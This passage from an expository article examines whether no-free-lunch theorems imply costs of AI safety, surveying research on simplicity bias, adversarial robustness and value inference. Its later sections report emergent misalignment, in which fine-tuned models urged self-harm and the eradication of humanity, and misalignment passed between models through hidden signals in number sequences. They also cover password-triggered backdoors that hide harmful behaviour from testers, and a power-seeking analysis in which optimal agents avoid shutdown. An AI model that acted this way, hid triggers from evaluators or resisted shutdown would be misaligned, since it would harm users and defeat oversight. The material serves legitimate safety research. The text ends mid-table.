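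These results assume that we score each search using only its own output. With several objectives, researchers often use *comparative measures* instead, which score one search against another. Corne and Knowles proved a "Free Leftovers" theorem for such measures. For a certain class of problems and a suitable comparative measure, every algorithm outperforms at least one other over the whole class. McDermott explains why the usual proof fails. Each algorithm produces every possible sequence of scores on some problem, but two sequences that one pair of algorithms produces on the same problem may never occur together for a different pair.

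Counting wins, a simple comparative measure, shows how little such an advantage may mean. On the four problems where exactly one option scores 1, the order 00, 01, 10, 11 finds the 1 sooner than the order 11, 00, 01, 10 on three problems out of four. By the same margin, the second order beats 10, 11, 00, 01, which beats 01, 10, 11, 00, which beats the first order. All four orders need 2.5 tries on average. A safer system could therefore win or lose most of its comparisons with a rival without any difference in average performance. Developers often compare language models by their win rates, which are comparative measures of this kind.

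### Answers to the three readings

The theorems imply that a system with a safety-promoting bias does worse on some distribution of problems than it would without the bias, but this is a weak claim. Total performance over all problems is fixed, so a bias that helps a search on one problem must hurt it on another. By the same argument, the search without the bias does worse than the biased one on some problems. The argument is not specific to safety and applies equally to a bias toward trying options in alphabetical order.

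The argument also applies only within a fixed set of options. McDermott describes the common mistake of concluding from the theorem that an algorithm that plans routes well must be bad at fitting formulas to data. The theorem does not connect these tasks because their options differ. One could define a single space that includes both, but McDermott points out that the algorithm does not run on that space. This objection is weaker for a language model, whose outputs are strings of text whatever the task.

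Even within one set of options, the losses may fall on problems nobody cares about. McDermott informally distinguishes problems whose scores guide a search toward good options, deceptive problems whose scores lead it away, and random problems, which are by far the most numerous. A search could beat blind guessing in every area of application if the offsetting losses fell on deceptive or random problems that never come up. He argues that general-purpose algorithms may already be specialized in this way, because researchers have spent decades keeping what worked. The losses that offset the gains from a safety-promoting bias could also fall on problems that never come up.

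The theorem implies that the biased and unbiased systems perform equally well on average over all problems, so the average reading, that the biased system does worse, is false. The bias has no average benefit either, as long as performance depends only on the scores. If harm depends on which options a search tries, as it does with option 11, the bias can reduce average harm without lowering average performance.

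Whether the deployment reading is true depends on the system and its use. In the option 11 example, caution produces a gain under one distribution and a loss under another, and conservation holds under neither. Anyone who claims that a safety measure will reduce performance in use has to show that harmful options are unusually good there, or find some other source of the loss.

McDermott argues that a theorem is not probabilistic evidence for its conclusion when its assumptions fail. He is replying to Yuen and Zhang, who accept that real problems have structure that algorithms can exploit, but still take the no-free-lunch theorem to show that no single algorithm is likely to do well on all of them. His reply also applies to the similar argument that the theorem is at least suggestive evidence that a safety-promoting bias reduces performance elsewhere. There may be other evidence for that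 conclusion, but it has to support the conclusion without help from the theorem.

If a language model's scores fall after safety training, the loss is real, but it does not confirm the no-free-lunch theorems. McDermott makes a similar criticism of a traffic simulation study that took varied results across 42 experiments as proof of the theorems. Forty-two problems are far too few for conservation of performance to constrain the results.

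### The certainty and scope conjecture

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, uses the theorems to support the conjecture that an AI system cannot both handle a wide range of inputs and outputs and be guaranteed never to err. One implication, according to Floridi, is that regulators' demands for self-driving cars that never have accidents are in tension with the complexity of real roads.

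Floridi defines the *certainty* C(M) of a system M as one minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its *scope* S(M) is the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs. The conjecture is that

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system, where k is a constant that does not depend on the system. Among several lines of support, Floridi cites Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper as showing that a system cannot combine broad generalization with maximal performance.

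The theorem does not support this inference. Floridi assumes a single specification, which gives the correct answer to every input. The theorem is about averages over many problems, and it matters when a searcher does not know which of them is the true one. If the specification is known and computable, a programmer can implement it, and no conservation theorem prevents the program from being right every time.

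The theorem also gives no reason to prefer narrow systems to broad ones. A specialist that does well on a few problems has the same average performance over all problems as a generalist that does fairly well on many.

The inequality fails under the published definitions, partly because Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of breadth. The set of all texts of up to 1,000 characters includes almost any question a person might type, yet a very short program can list it, so its complexity is low. A set of 1,000 texts of 1,000 characters each, chosen at random, is far narrower, but with 128 possible characters it takes about seven million bits to describe. A program that reverses each text on this list never makes a mistake, so its certainty is 1 and its scope is at least seven million bits. A long enough random list gives a scope greater than any proposed k.

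The same construction works for any program that someone has proved correct, such as a verified compiler given a long and irregular list of programs to translate. This matters because Floridi exempts trivial devices with very restricted domains, and might say that reversing text is trivial. Floridi also requires k to be less than 1, so a system with perfect certainty would need a scope of less than one bit. This would rule out Floridi's own examples of high certainty, such as programs verified with the proof assistant Coq.

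The informal idea may still be true despite these objections. Verifying a system that handles open-ended inputs is hard in practice, and Floridi gives other reasons for expecting a trade-off, including known limits on what programs can prove about other programs. Floridi suspects the conjecture will turn out to be an "empirical regularity" rather than a theorem.

### What the theorems rule out for general systems

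Similar arguments about generality appear in online discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an unknown function whose outputs were each set by a separate, secret die roll. Knowing some of the outputs doesn't help in guessing another. Byrnes regards this as the essence of the theorem and concludes that it has "basically nothing to do with AGI", because inventing technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like guessing dice rolls.

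To show how little the theorem rules out, Byrnes describes an AI as capable as the world's research community, with every researcher thinking a thousand times faster and able to copy themselves. This AI would still do no better than chance at guessing the dice. Neither would a version with a strong safety-promoting bias, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that version to be worse at research.

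AISafety.info makes a similar reply to people who take the theorems to show that worries about AGI are overblown. No system can perform well in every possible universe, but an AGI needs to perform well only in ours, which has a lot of structure to exploit. The same reply applies to safety, because a safety-promoting bias has to work only in our universe, and the universes in which it backfires may all be hypothetical.

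An opponent can cause some of those failures. Byrnes notes that there are sequences of bits on which even Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favours simple explanations, does worse than chance forever. A commenter on the post describes how to build such a sequence by always choosing the next bit that the predictor considers less likely. Someone who knows a system's safety-promoting bias can use it against the system in a similar way. If an opponent always hides the prize at option 11, the cautious search needs four tries every time, while a search in random order needs 2.5 on average. The bias adds 1.5 tries on average here because of the opponent's choice, not because of conservation.

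Another commenter suggested that the theorem therefore implies that we should plan for the worst case when we face a strong opponent. Someone replied that if every function is equally likely, every policy does equally well, so that possibility should not influence what we do.

Option 11 shows why this is right. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that conservation holds, in which case option 11 scores 1 with probability 25%, and a 50% chance that the true probability is 10%. Overall, option 11 then scores 1 with probability 17.5%, and the cautious search is faster by 0.3 tries, half its lead of 0.6 tries when the probability is certainly 10%. Giving more weight to the case where conservation holds shrinks this lead but never reverses it.

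## How real training data break the conditions

Researchers have compressed data to study how far real problems depart from the uniform distribution. Their measurements rely on the same kind of counting as Jansen's example. There are so few short programs that at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string. So fewer than one in 10²⁹ of all possible files of any given length can be shortened by 100 bits or more.

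A function that gives a 0 or a 1 for each of a million inputs can be written as a string of a million bits. Almost all such strings are incompressible, so almost all such functions are too. If all functions are equally likely, as in Wolpert's theorem for learning, the true one almost certainly has no pattern to find.

### Compressing real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, tested whether real data look random. They compressed a large set of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, with the standard program bzip2. Including the program needed to decompress them, the reviews took up 393.2 megabytes and the speech 8.36 gigabytes. If the original bits had been random, the chance of compressing the reviews that far would have been less than one in 10^(1.29 billion), and even smaller for the speech.

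A wasteful file format can also make data compressible, so Goldblum and colleagues shuffled both data sets and compressed them again. Once compressed, the shuffled reviews took up more than twice as much space as the originals, and the shuffled speech took up about 16% more, so some of the original compression must have come from patterns in the data.

Reviews and recordings are inputs, but the theorem for learning concerns the correct answers, or labels. Any classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them. Suppose a classifier predicts a million yes-or-no labels, assigns each prediction a 90% chance of being right, and is right 90% of the time. Given the inputs and the classifier, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 469,000 bits. If describing the classifier takes another 100,000 bits, the total is still far below a million. Goldblum and colleagues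 used trained networks this way to compress the labels of most of the tables they tried and of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### One bias for many kinds of data

Compressible data could still require a different bias for each subject. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on unrelated subjects, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one entry per pixel. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network predicted the labels well, even though it was designed to use patterns among neighbouring pixels and those patterns had no meaning in these images.

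Simplicity accounts for most of this success. If the training and test cases come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of bits in a compressed description of the trained network. With 50,000 examples and a description of 1,000 bits, for instance, the true error is at most 8.3 percentage points above the training error, with 95% confidence. On the tables, the limits calculated this way came close to the errors that Goldblum and colleagues measured.

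They also tested language models. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on number sequences generated from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

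GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. Each version generated 100,000 strings of 100 binary symbols. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random strings had an average complexity of 98.36. Strings from the untrained models averaged about 98.0, a very small difference but too consistent to be chance. Strings from trained models averaged between 46 and 61, so on this measure nearly all of the preference came from training.

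Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues bears on whether a gain on some problems requires a loss on others. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on small data sets, while the larger Swin-B does better on ImageNet, which is much larger. They combined the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that favoured the small network unless the data required the large one.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
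|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| Swin-B | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| Combination | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combination nearly matches the better network on all three. But it needs more computation, and a similar combination with another large network lost about three points on CIFAR-100. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that no one can prove that all real data share this structure.

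### Simplicity bias in neural networks

These results leave open whether simplicity bias makes networks generalize or merely accompanies generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by changing the strength of the bias. Their networks learned functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The networks trained on 64 of the strings until they made no mistakes on them, then predicted the answers for the other 64.

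In one type of network, a wider spread of random starting parameters weakens the bias toward simple functions. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but networks with either level of bias did poorly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picked at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

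The three learners still perform equally badly on average over all 3 × 10³⁸ targets, because the strongly biased network's losses on a vast number of patternless targets cancel its gains on simple ones.

The bias has to be extremely strong to have this effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. Even the weakly biased network was about 10²⁵ times as likely to start with one of the simplest functions as with an average one, yet it often settled on overly complex functions. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function halves with each additional bit, which cancels the growth in the number of functions. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes this cancellation as exact.

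Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a model can be flexible and still have a strong bias. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise. He calls this preference for simpler curves a *soft inductive bias*, because it ranks the possible answers without excluding any. Larger neural networks often have a stronger bias of this kind. The reason is still an open question, though one suggestion is that simple solutions take up a growing share of the possible parameter settings as networks grow.

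Wilson prefers soft biases to hard constraints. In one study he cites, networks with a soft preference for symmetric answers did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the data were symmetric, and much better when the data were not. A soft preference for harmless behaviour should likewise reduce performance only slightly where it is mistaken, because data can override it. But data can also override it where it is right, which a hard constraint would prevent.

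### Narrow training with broad effects

The error limits above apply only when new cases come from the same source as the training data. Under the uniform distribution, a learner's training data carry no information about any other input, even a similar one, so training a model to write bad code would give no reason to expect bad medical advice from it.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an exception. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller data set) using 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* and did not find it in models fine-tuned on secure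 code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave models no bad answers to copy and only rewarded them for answering incorrectly.

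Wang and colleagues trace the effect to *personas*, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and found ten that strongly control misalignment. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

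*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, bad code and violent advice are linked because the same kind of character would produce both.

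This explanation is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts that emphasize the intent the data imply or the training process, and note that each rests on different data and models. Some evidence suggests that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no convincing solution that fit the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when persona-related directions in the network's activity were blocked during fine-tuning, misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data. In earlier work, models trained with a softer penalty still became misaligned by other routes.

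### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only two showed it consistently, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested, including two large Qwen models.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, stopping before it appeared preserved 93% of the progress on the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of them, so the model could learn most of the narrow skill without becoming misaligned. But that skill was writing insecure code, so the result does not show that useful skills always separate as cleanly from harmful ones.

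Standard tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour seemed aligned in ordinary evaluations. But they gave misaligned answers when the instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code in the training data rose.

Some links are invisible to a human reader. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

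Measurements of the effect depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 data sets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone cannot explain the effect.

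### Safety can spread too

The same kind of link can transfer safety from one task to another. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, began with a small model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They also tested it on other categories of harm, some of which did not appear in this training at all.

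All eight models trained this way became much safer. Even the model that improved least had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower than before. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well on this test, because all the requests in it are harmful. But the training answers followed different ethical theories, and most of the models came to endorse beliefs typical of their theory, which a general habit of refusing would not explain.

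Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse misalignment caused by insecure code, and that good examples from an unrelated subject could also work. The uniform distribution would give no reason to expect either result. With real data, a safety-promoting bias may improve or damage behaviour on other distributions, depending on what the model has learned to associate with safe behaviour.

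### Where the conditions nearly hold

Some problems come close to the uniform case. If someone assigns labels by tossing a coin, no learner can predict the unseen ones better than chance, although a large network can memorize the ones it has seen. Goldblum and colleagues proved a related limit on how well a classifier can fit random labels. With a million such labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can reduce its average log loss by only about 1% compared with guessing, apart from small correction terms.

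Secret keys are a similar case for search. Suppose a lock accepts one randomly chosen 128-bit key and gives no hint when a guess is close. This is the needle-in-a-haystack problem, and every order of guessing takes the same number of guesses on average. At a billion guesses per second, the average search would take about 5 × 10²¹ years.

The same difficulty could arise in testing a model for safety. If a model behaves harmfully only after an exact random password, testers who see only its outputs can only guess the password. Testers who can also examine its internal activity might do better. The triggers in *Conditional misalignment* are much easier to find because they are ordinary references to coding, which a sensible tester would try.

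An adversary can also make a system fail by choosing the problem, including its correct answers, to be the worst case for that system, like the opponent who always hides the prize at option 11. The conditions do not explain this failure, because an average over all problems does not describe a problem chosen to defeat one system.

Someone who attacks a language model usually has less power than this adversary, because the attacker chooses the input but not the correct answer. If a user disguises a request for a weapon, the safe response is still to refuse, and the attacker looks for a wording that the model handles badly. Goldblum and colleagues make the same distinction between a problem that a learner cannot learn and a test input on which a trained model fails. An attacker may find a rare failure in a model that is almost always right, so a low average error does not protect against attacks.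 The model's success on other inputs does not require that failure, because a better model might get this input right as well.

### Separating values from mistakes

Simplicity helps networks predict data, but it may not help them learn what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain this behaviour with a *reward function*, which represents the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's mistakes.

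Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on most rainy days but sometimes leaves it at home. Several explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Staying dry | Sensibly, but she sometimes forgets |
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Getting wet | By the reverse of the sensible but forgetful method |

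With no assumptions about the planner, any values at all are compatible with her behaviour. In other no-free-lunch problems, a preference for simple explanations usually breaks the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it fails here:

1. Every explanation contains the behaviour, because applying the planner to the values produces it. The shortest explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone.
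2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations in the middle of the table. They are therefore among the simplest.
3. Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length. Wanting to get wet is therefore about as simple an explanation as wanting to stay dry.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations take little code to write. Without that assumption, someone could invent a language in which a single letter stands for the correct explanation.

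Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and in which situations, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The reversal in step 3 does not depend on this claim, and is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

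More observations would not help, because all five explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Asking the woman what she wants would not help either, because her answer is another action to explain. If she says she wants to stay dry, the reversed explanation is that she wants to get wet and misreports it.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about one another's values and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*. An AI system could start from some of them and infer the rest from data. Assuming that people are roughly rational, for example, would rule out the reversed explanation.

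Training on human judgements can also supply such assumptions. A language model can learn from what people write which actions they call mistakes. A developer who trains the model to act on those judgements assumes that they are a good guide to values. That assumption may be reasonable, but it comes from the developer's choice, not from a preference for simplicity.

### When the simpler solution is unsafe

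Training might favour an unsafe solution even when the data do specify the right behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, base this concern on a result about Bayesian inference, a method that assigns probabilities to possible solutions and updates them as data arrive. They compare a simple solution that makes some errors with a more complex one that is accurate. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

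c ln n − d n

where c measures how much more complex the accurate solution is, and d is how much worse the simple one fits the average example. The simple solution is favoured as long as n / ln n is less than c/d.

For example, suppose c is 10 and the simple solution does worse on one example in 1,000, by one unit of loss each time. Inference then favours the simple solution until there are about 117,000 examples. If the difference shows up in only one example in 10,000, the threshold rises to about 1.4 million. The danger is greatest when the situations that matter for safety are rare in the data. If developers raise the share of these situations to one in ten, about 650 examples are enough.

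Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that usually follows the rules may be much simpler than adopting those values. They add that compressing a trained model to fit on a phone or robot could make the problem worse.

Their formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that the two can behave alike. In that experiment, small networks first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that fit the training data better. This result supports the mechanism but does not show that the mechanism has made any deployed system unsafe.

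With enough data, the formula always favours the accurate solution, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. This is reassuring only if some of the data distinguish the two solutions. None of the mazes did when every door was red, so d is zero and more mazes of the same kind would not correct the wrong goal.

The concern also depends on safe behaviour being the more complex option. That may be true for an untrained network, but not for one that has already learned to imitate helpful characters. Experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples can bring out broadly safer behaviour in a pretrained model. Emergent misalignment shows that harmful behaviour can be just as easy to bring out.

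Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss two objections to their wider proposal to develop a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure. The first is that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The second is that such a theory may be out of reach. They accept this possibility, but point to recent progress in finding interpretable features inside large models.

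Another response is to change the learner's bias. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting a simple solution to a problem that has long resisted one, because it probably relies on superficial features that will fail in a new setting. The method uses a small network to detect shortcuts in the training data, on the principle that anything such a limited network can learn about a hard problem is suspect. This bias could make a system safer when conditions change, but it could also lead the system to discard a simple rule that is correct.

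## Safety costs that follow from other assumptions

A learner that avoids relying on some features of its data loses the information in them. Researchers have proved that this loss can be unavoidable for classifiers under attack, and their proof concerns one fixed distribution rather than an average over all problems. Other proofs derive a cost of safety from the layout of an agent's environment or from the number of values on which people and AI systems must agree.

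### Robustness against accuracy

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail, such as a photo of a cat with tiny changes to its pixels. A classifier's *standard accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. Its *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right when an attacker may change each feature by up to a fixed amount ε. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial examples.

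Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem on which no classifier can score highly on both measures. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

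Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so that the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

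A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for all classifiers. If ε is at least 2η and a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gives both the same answer, which is right for only one of them. These altered inputs make up 95% of all attacked inputs, while their lookalikes make up 5% of ordinary inputs. Each percentage point of standard accuracy that a classifier gives up can therefore gain it at most 19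 points of robust accuracy (95 divided by 5).

The limit holds for any amount of training data or computing power, but it assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the weak ones. The tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who expects attacks, because giving up just under five percentage points of standard accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%.

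Tsipras and colleagues also measured the effect on real images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 92.2% standard accuracy but failed on every image when an attacker could change each pixel by 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training against that attack raised robust accuracy to 41.9% and lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. But on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against one weak attack slightly raised standard accuracy, from 99.31% to 99.41%. The benefit was larger when the network was trained on few images.

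### Whether real classes overlap

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image datasets do not resemble this problem. They looked for the closest pair of training images from different classes, measuring the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

| Data set | Typical attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
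|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the classes are always more than twice the attack size apart. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. On CIFAR-10, an altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the attack cannot change the classifier's answer. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because normal distributions have unlimited range and the strong feature sometimes takes the other class's value.

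Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. But they measured only the images in each collection, and unseen images of different classes may be closer together. Constructing their classifier also requires knowing every image that could belong to a class, so the proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to learn it.

The networks trained for robustness still lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, so the difficulty was in generalizing to new images. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped. With dropout on SVHN, one robust method reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training, but its robust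 accuracy was only 55%.

A shortage of data could explain this gap. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an enormous amount of data. Each input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. An ordinary learner can use the tiny feature alone. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to predict the label from the large features, and the rule connecting them to the label may be any function.

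With 50,000 training examples, 22 large features are enough to keep a learner's robust accuracy near chance, averaged over all possible rules. The features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the learner can do no better than chance on average, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

This proof does use conservation, because it assumes that all functions of the large features are equally likely. Real images have patterns in their large features too, so the exact result does not apply to them. Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

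More recent theory also suggests that the loss can be small in principle. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundaries that the most accurate and the most robust classifiers draw in two-class problems, with no limit on how complex the classifiers may be. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart, where ε is the size of the attack. If it has corners, they are at most a constant times √ε apart, so making the attack 100 times smaller makes this limit 10 times smaller.

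Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the probability of each class varies continuously across inputs, which rules out a strong feature with only two values. Their guarantee for finite data may need up to the order of 1/ε^(3d) examples for d features, or 10³⁰ examples for ten features and an ε of 0.1.

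In practice, adversarially trained models still lose standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with one type of attack to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points.

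Making a model robust to attacks may also affect how well it handles changes in its data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies data in which some features predict the label only by coincidence and finds that whether the two kinds of robustness conflict depends on how separable the features are.

### When safe and unsafe changes look alike

Overlap creates a similar cost for an AI system that improves itself. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate is a classifier that sees certain features of a change, and those features have overlapping distributions for safe and unsafe changes. At every step,

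share of safe changes accepted ≤ C × (share of unsafe changes accepted)^β

where C and β depend on how much the distributions differ, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time, fast enough to keep the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite however long the system runs. Scrivens proves that, if the share of unsafe changes accepted falls at least as fast as a power of the step number greater than one, the expected number of safe acceptances is finite too. The system eventually stops improving.

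For example, suppose the gate decides whether to accept a change based on one number. That number is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with equal standard deviations and means one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

A gate that proves safety mathematically avoids this limit because it uses more information than the overlapping features. Scrivens tested such a gate on changes to GPT-2. It accepted 35.2% of safe changes and, if the estimated constants in its proofs were correct, no unsafe ones. Scrivens distinguishes the limit from the no-free-lunch theorems because it concerns a conflict between two aims within a single domain.

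### Keeping options open

People may want an agent to accept being switched off, but this can conflict with the agent's goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how often this conflict arises, using *Markov decision processes*, which model an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward that depends on its state. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

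Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is permanent, or carry on and then stay forever in one of two places, A or B. What counts is its average reward in the long run. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which gives six possible arrangements:

| Rewards of shutdown, A, B | Reward if it shuts down | Best reward if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 |
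| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
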